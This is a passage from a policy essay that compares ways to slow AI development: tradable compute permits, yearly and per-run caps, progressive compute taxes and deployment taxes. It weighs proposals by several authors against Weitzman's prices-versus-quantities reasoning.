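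Other risks also lower the persistence factor. If the same catastrophe has a 10 percent chance each year of happening for unrelated reasons, a lasting mistake can do harm in a later year only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. This works like a higher discount rate. For a stock that never decays, it reduces the factor from 21 to 7.

### Permits for compute

Several proposals would limit AI by copying the carbon permit market. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, set out one for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap their total compute in each period, and let developers trade permits. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. The permits would control a flow, the compute used for large training runs.

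The number of permits a developer needs per FLOP would also depend on its safeguards, as judged by independent evaluators. Suppose the yearly cap is $10^{27}$ permits, a careful developer needs half a permit per FLOP, and a careless one needs two. Careful developers could use $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP if they held all the permits, while careless ones could use only $5\times10^{26}$. The scheme therefore caps compute weighted by estimated risk rather than total compute. This is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it makes the evaluators' judgement matter as much as it does under a monthly risk ceiling.

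Trading compute permits can increase AI risk even when total compute stays the same. Carbon markets don't have this problem, because the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is the same whichever power company uses the permits. An AI developer that buys the permits of nine others can replace ten runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP with a single run of $10^{27}$. The most capable model then becomes much stronger, and in the formula for step hazard this advance creates the danger. A permit market for compute would therefore need a separate limit on the size of each run.

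Christoph points out that the European Union's carbon market also began badly. Regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, but after they tightened the cap, covered emissions fell by about 47 percent. A compute cap would also have to shrink every year to keep up with more efficient algorithms.

Christoph also warns that "compute is not harm" and that developers may split workloads to stay below the thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and argues that compute thresholds shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. They are more useful for deciding which models deserve closer examination. This is a strong objection to treating a permit as proof that a run is acceptable, but a weaker one to using permits to limit total compute while evaluators examine each run.

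*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", in which Larsen and colleagues propose that countries cap their production of robots and compute, auction tradable permits, and share the revenue among citizens. The cap would limit additions to the chip stock, not how the chips are used. The paper treats the plan as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a universal payment. That is reasonable for the distribution of income but not for risk, because if chips turn out to be more valuable than the government expected, companies will buy more of them under a tax but not under a cap. Chip additions are large compared with the existing stock, so the difference could be substantial within a year.

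Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would instead apply permits to the compute that companies use to run models. They aim to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent a catastrophe. They estimate that an average query takes about $8\times10^{14}$ FLOP, so the 2.5 billion prompts a day that they attribute to OpenAI would take about $7\times10^{26}$ FLOP a year, comparable to a very large training run. Limiting this flow would reduce electricity use but leave a company free to train a more dangerous model.

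Whether a cap fixes the total also depends on how the government hands out permits. Bornstein and Bedi note that carbon markets often give companies free permits in proportion to their output, multiplied by a benchmark for efficient production, so a steelmaker that makes more steel gets more permits. An AI scheme that worked this way would limit the compute used for each answer but not the number of answers, so total compute could still rise.

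### A cap for sudden risks and a tax for gradual ones

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes using both a tax and a cap, each to control a different quantity. Calero is unsure whether governments should ever slow AI down but wants them to have suitable tools if they decide to.

| Rule | What it controls | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hard cap for each company | All compute used for research and development | To limit sudden risks, such as loss of control or catastrophic misuse |
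| Progressive tax below the cap | The same compute | To give society time to adapt to gradual harms |
| Cap on each training run | Compute used for one model | To prevent a large jump in capability and make evasion harder |
| Tax on deployment that rises with capability | Use of more powerful models | To slow the replacement of workers |

The first two rules cover more than a limit on training does. Calero estimates that the final training run uses about a tenth of a company's research and development compute, although this figure rests mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other work that leads to better methods. A cap on all research and development compute is one of the few ways a regulator could slow additions to the stock of algorithms.

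In line with Weitzman's rule, Calero reasons that a cap is better if harm jumps at some level, and a tax is better if harm rises smoothly. But a sudden catastrophe favours a cap only if the regulator has some idea where the jump is, as the example of the unknown critical amount showed. Calero gives another reason for a cap that doesn't depend on this knowledge. If capabilities grow at a limited rate, evaluators have a better chance of catching a dangerous ability soon after it appears. A cap can provide that information even when the expected damage curve is flat. Weitzman's formula leaves this benefit out because it assumes the regulator learns nothing along the way.

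The progressive tax is a good idea if danger rises with compute, because the rate can rise with the damage. But Calero would apply it company by company, and some dangers depend on the whole industry. If the first 4 units of research compute are tax-free, one company that uses 12 units pays tax on 8 of them, while three companies that use 4 units each pay nothing. This difference makes sense if the worry is one leader racing ahead, but if the worry is the spread of better methods, the three companies together may do as much harm as the one. Calero recognises part of this problem, noting that company-level caps would bind only the leaders while followers caught up, and that regulators might need an industry-wide cap too.

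A tax also weakens as AI becomes more valuable, because companies become willing to pay more for compute. Calero sees this as useful because it releases the pressure that builds up behind a cap, but also as a drawback because the tax gradually stops slowing companies down. Which matters more depends on why compute has become more valuable. The tax should let companies expand if they have found safer and more useful applications, but not if better methods have also made each FLOP more dangerous.

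Calero would not make the cap tradable, for much the same reason that Christoph's market needs a limit on run size. A FLOP in a frontier laboratory is not interchangeable with one in a start-up, whereas a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it. Companies could instead earn a higher cap by presenting a convincing safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress. Like Christoph's risk weights, this rewards safety work directly and depends just as much on who judges the evidence.

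The deployment tax is the least certain part. The case for it rests on the assumption that more capable systems replace workers while weaker ones mostly help them, and Calero says governments should check this assumption before using the tax. As with a token tax, companies could also avoid it by running open-weight models, which limits how high the rate can go.

### Taxing a danger that nobody can measure

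Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, review taxes for AI harms ranging from higher electricity bills to catastrophe. They argue that a tax should fall as close as possible to the activity that causes the harm. A tax on electricity suits the strain that data centres put on the grid, since utilities already meter electricity use. For catastrophic risk, they describe capability, probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative", which leaves no clear basis for setting a rate.

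The difficulty of measuring harm is an objection to caps as well as taxes. A regulator needs some idea of how much harm a cap would prevent to set it sensibly, and in Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the level of damage hurts both instruments equally. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust the exact tax rate or limit, but it doesn't by itself favor a cap.

Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as the price of permission and continue the harmful activity. For ordinary pollution, a correct tax should work this way, because some activities are worth more than the harm they do. But it is dangerous if the rate is too low and the harm is irreversible. Permits also let companies pay and proceed, but a cap limits how many can do so, however highly each company values its run.

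For the risks of large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits, because those are easier to define than harmful uses. They acknowledge that such taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. In the earlier example of a run that is worth \$500 million to its developer and does \$910 million in harm to everyone else, a 50 percent tax on the profit would still leave the developer with \$250 million, so the run would go ahead. The tax would raise money from the companies that gain most from AI, but it would reduce risk much less than a charge on the run itself.

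A tax too low to change what developers do could still pay for tests of how danger rises with compute. Faivre and Cen note that the US government's 2026 budget provided at least \$55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including up to \$10 million for the centre that tests advanced models. The compute tax in the earlier example would raise \$100 million from a single large training run. Congress can also pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other rules need a larger majority in the Senate.
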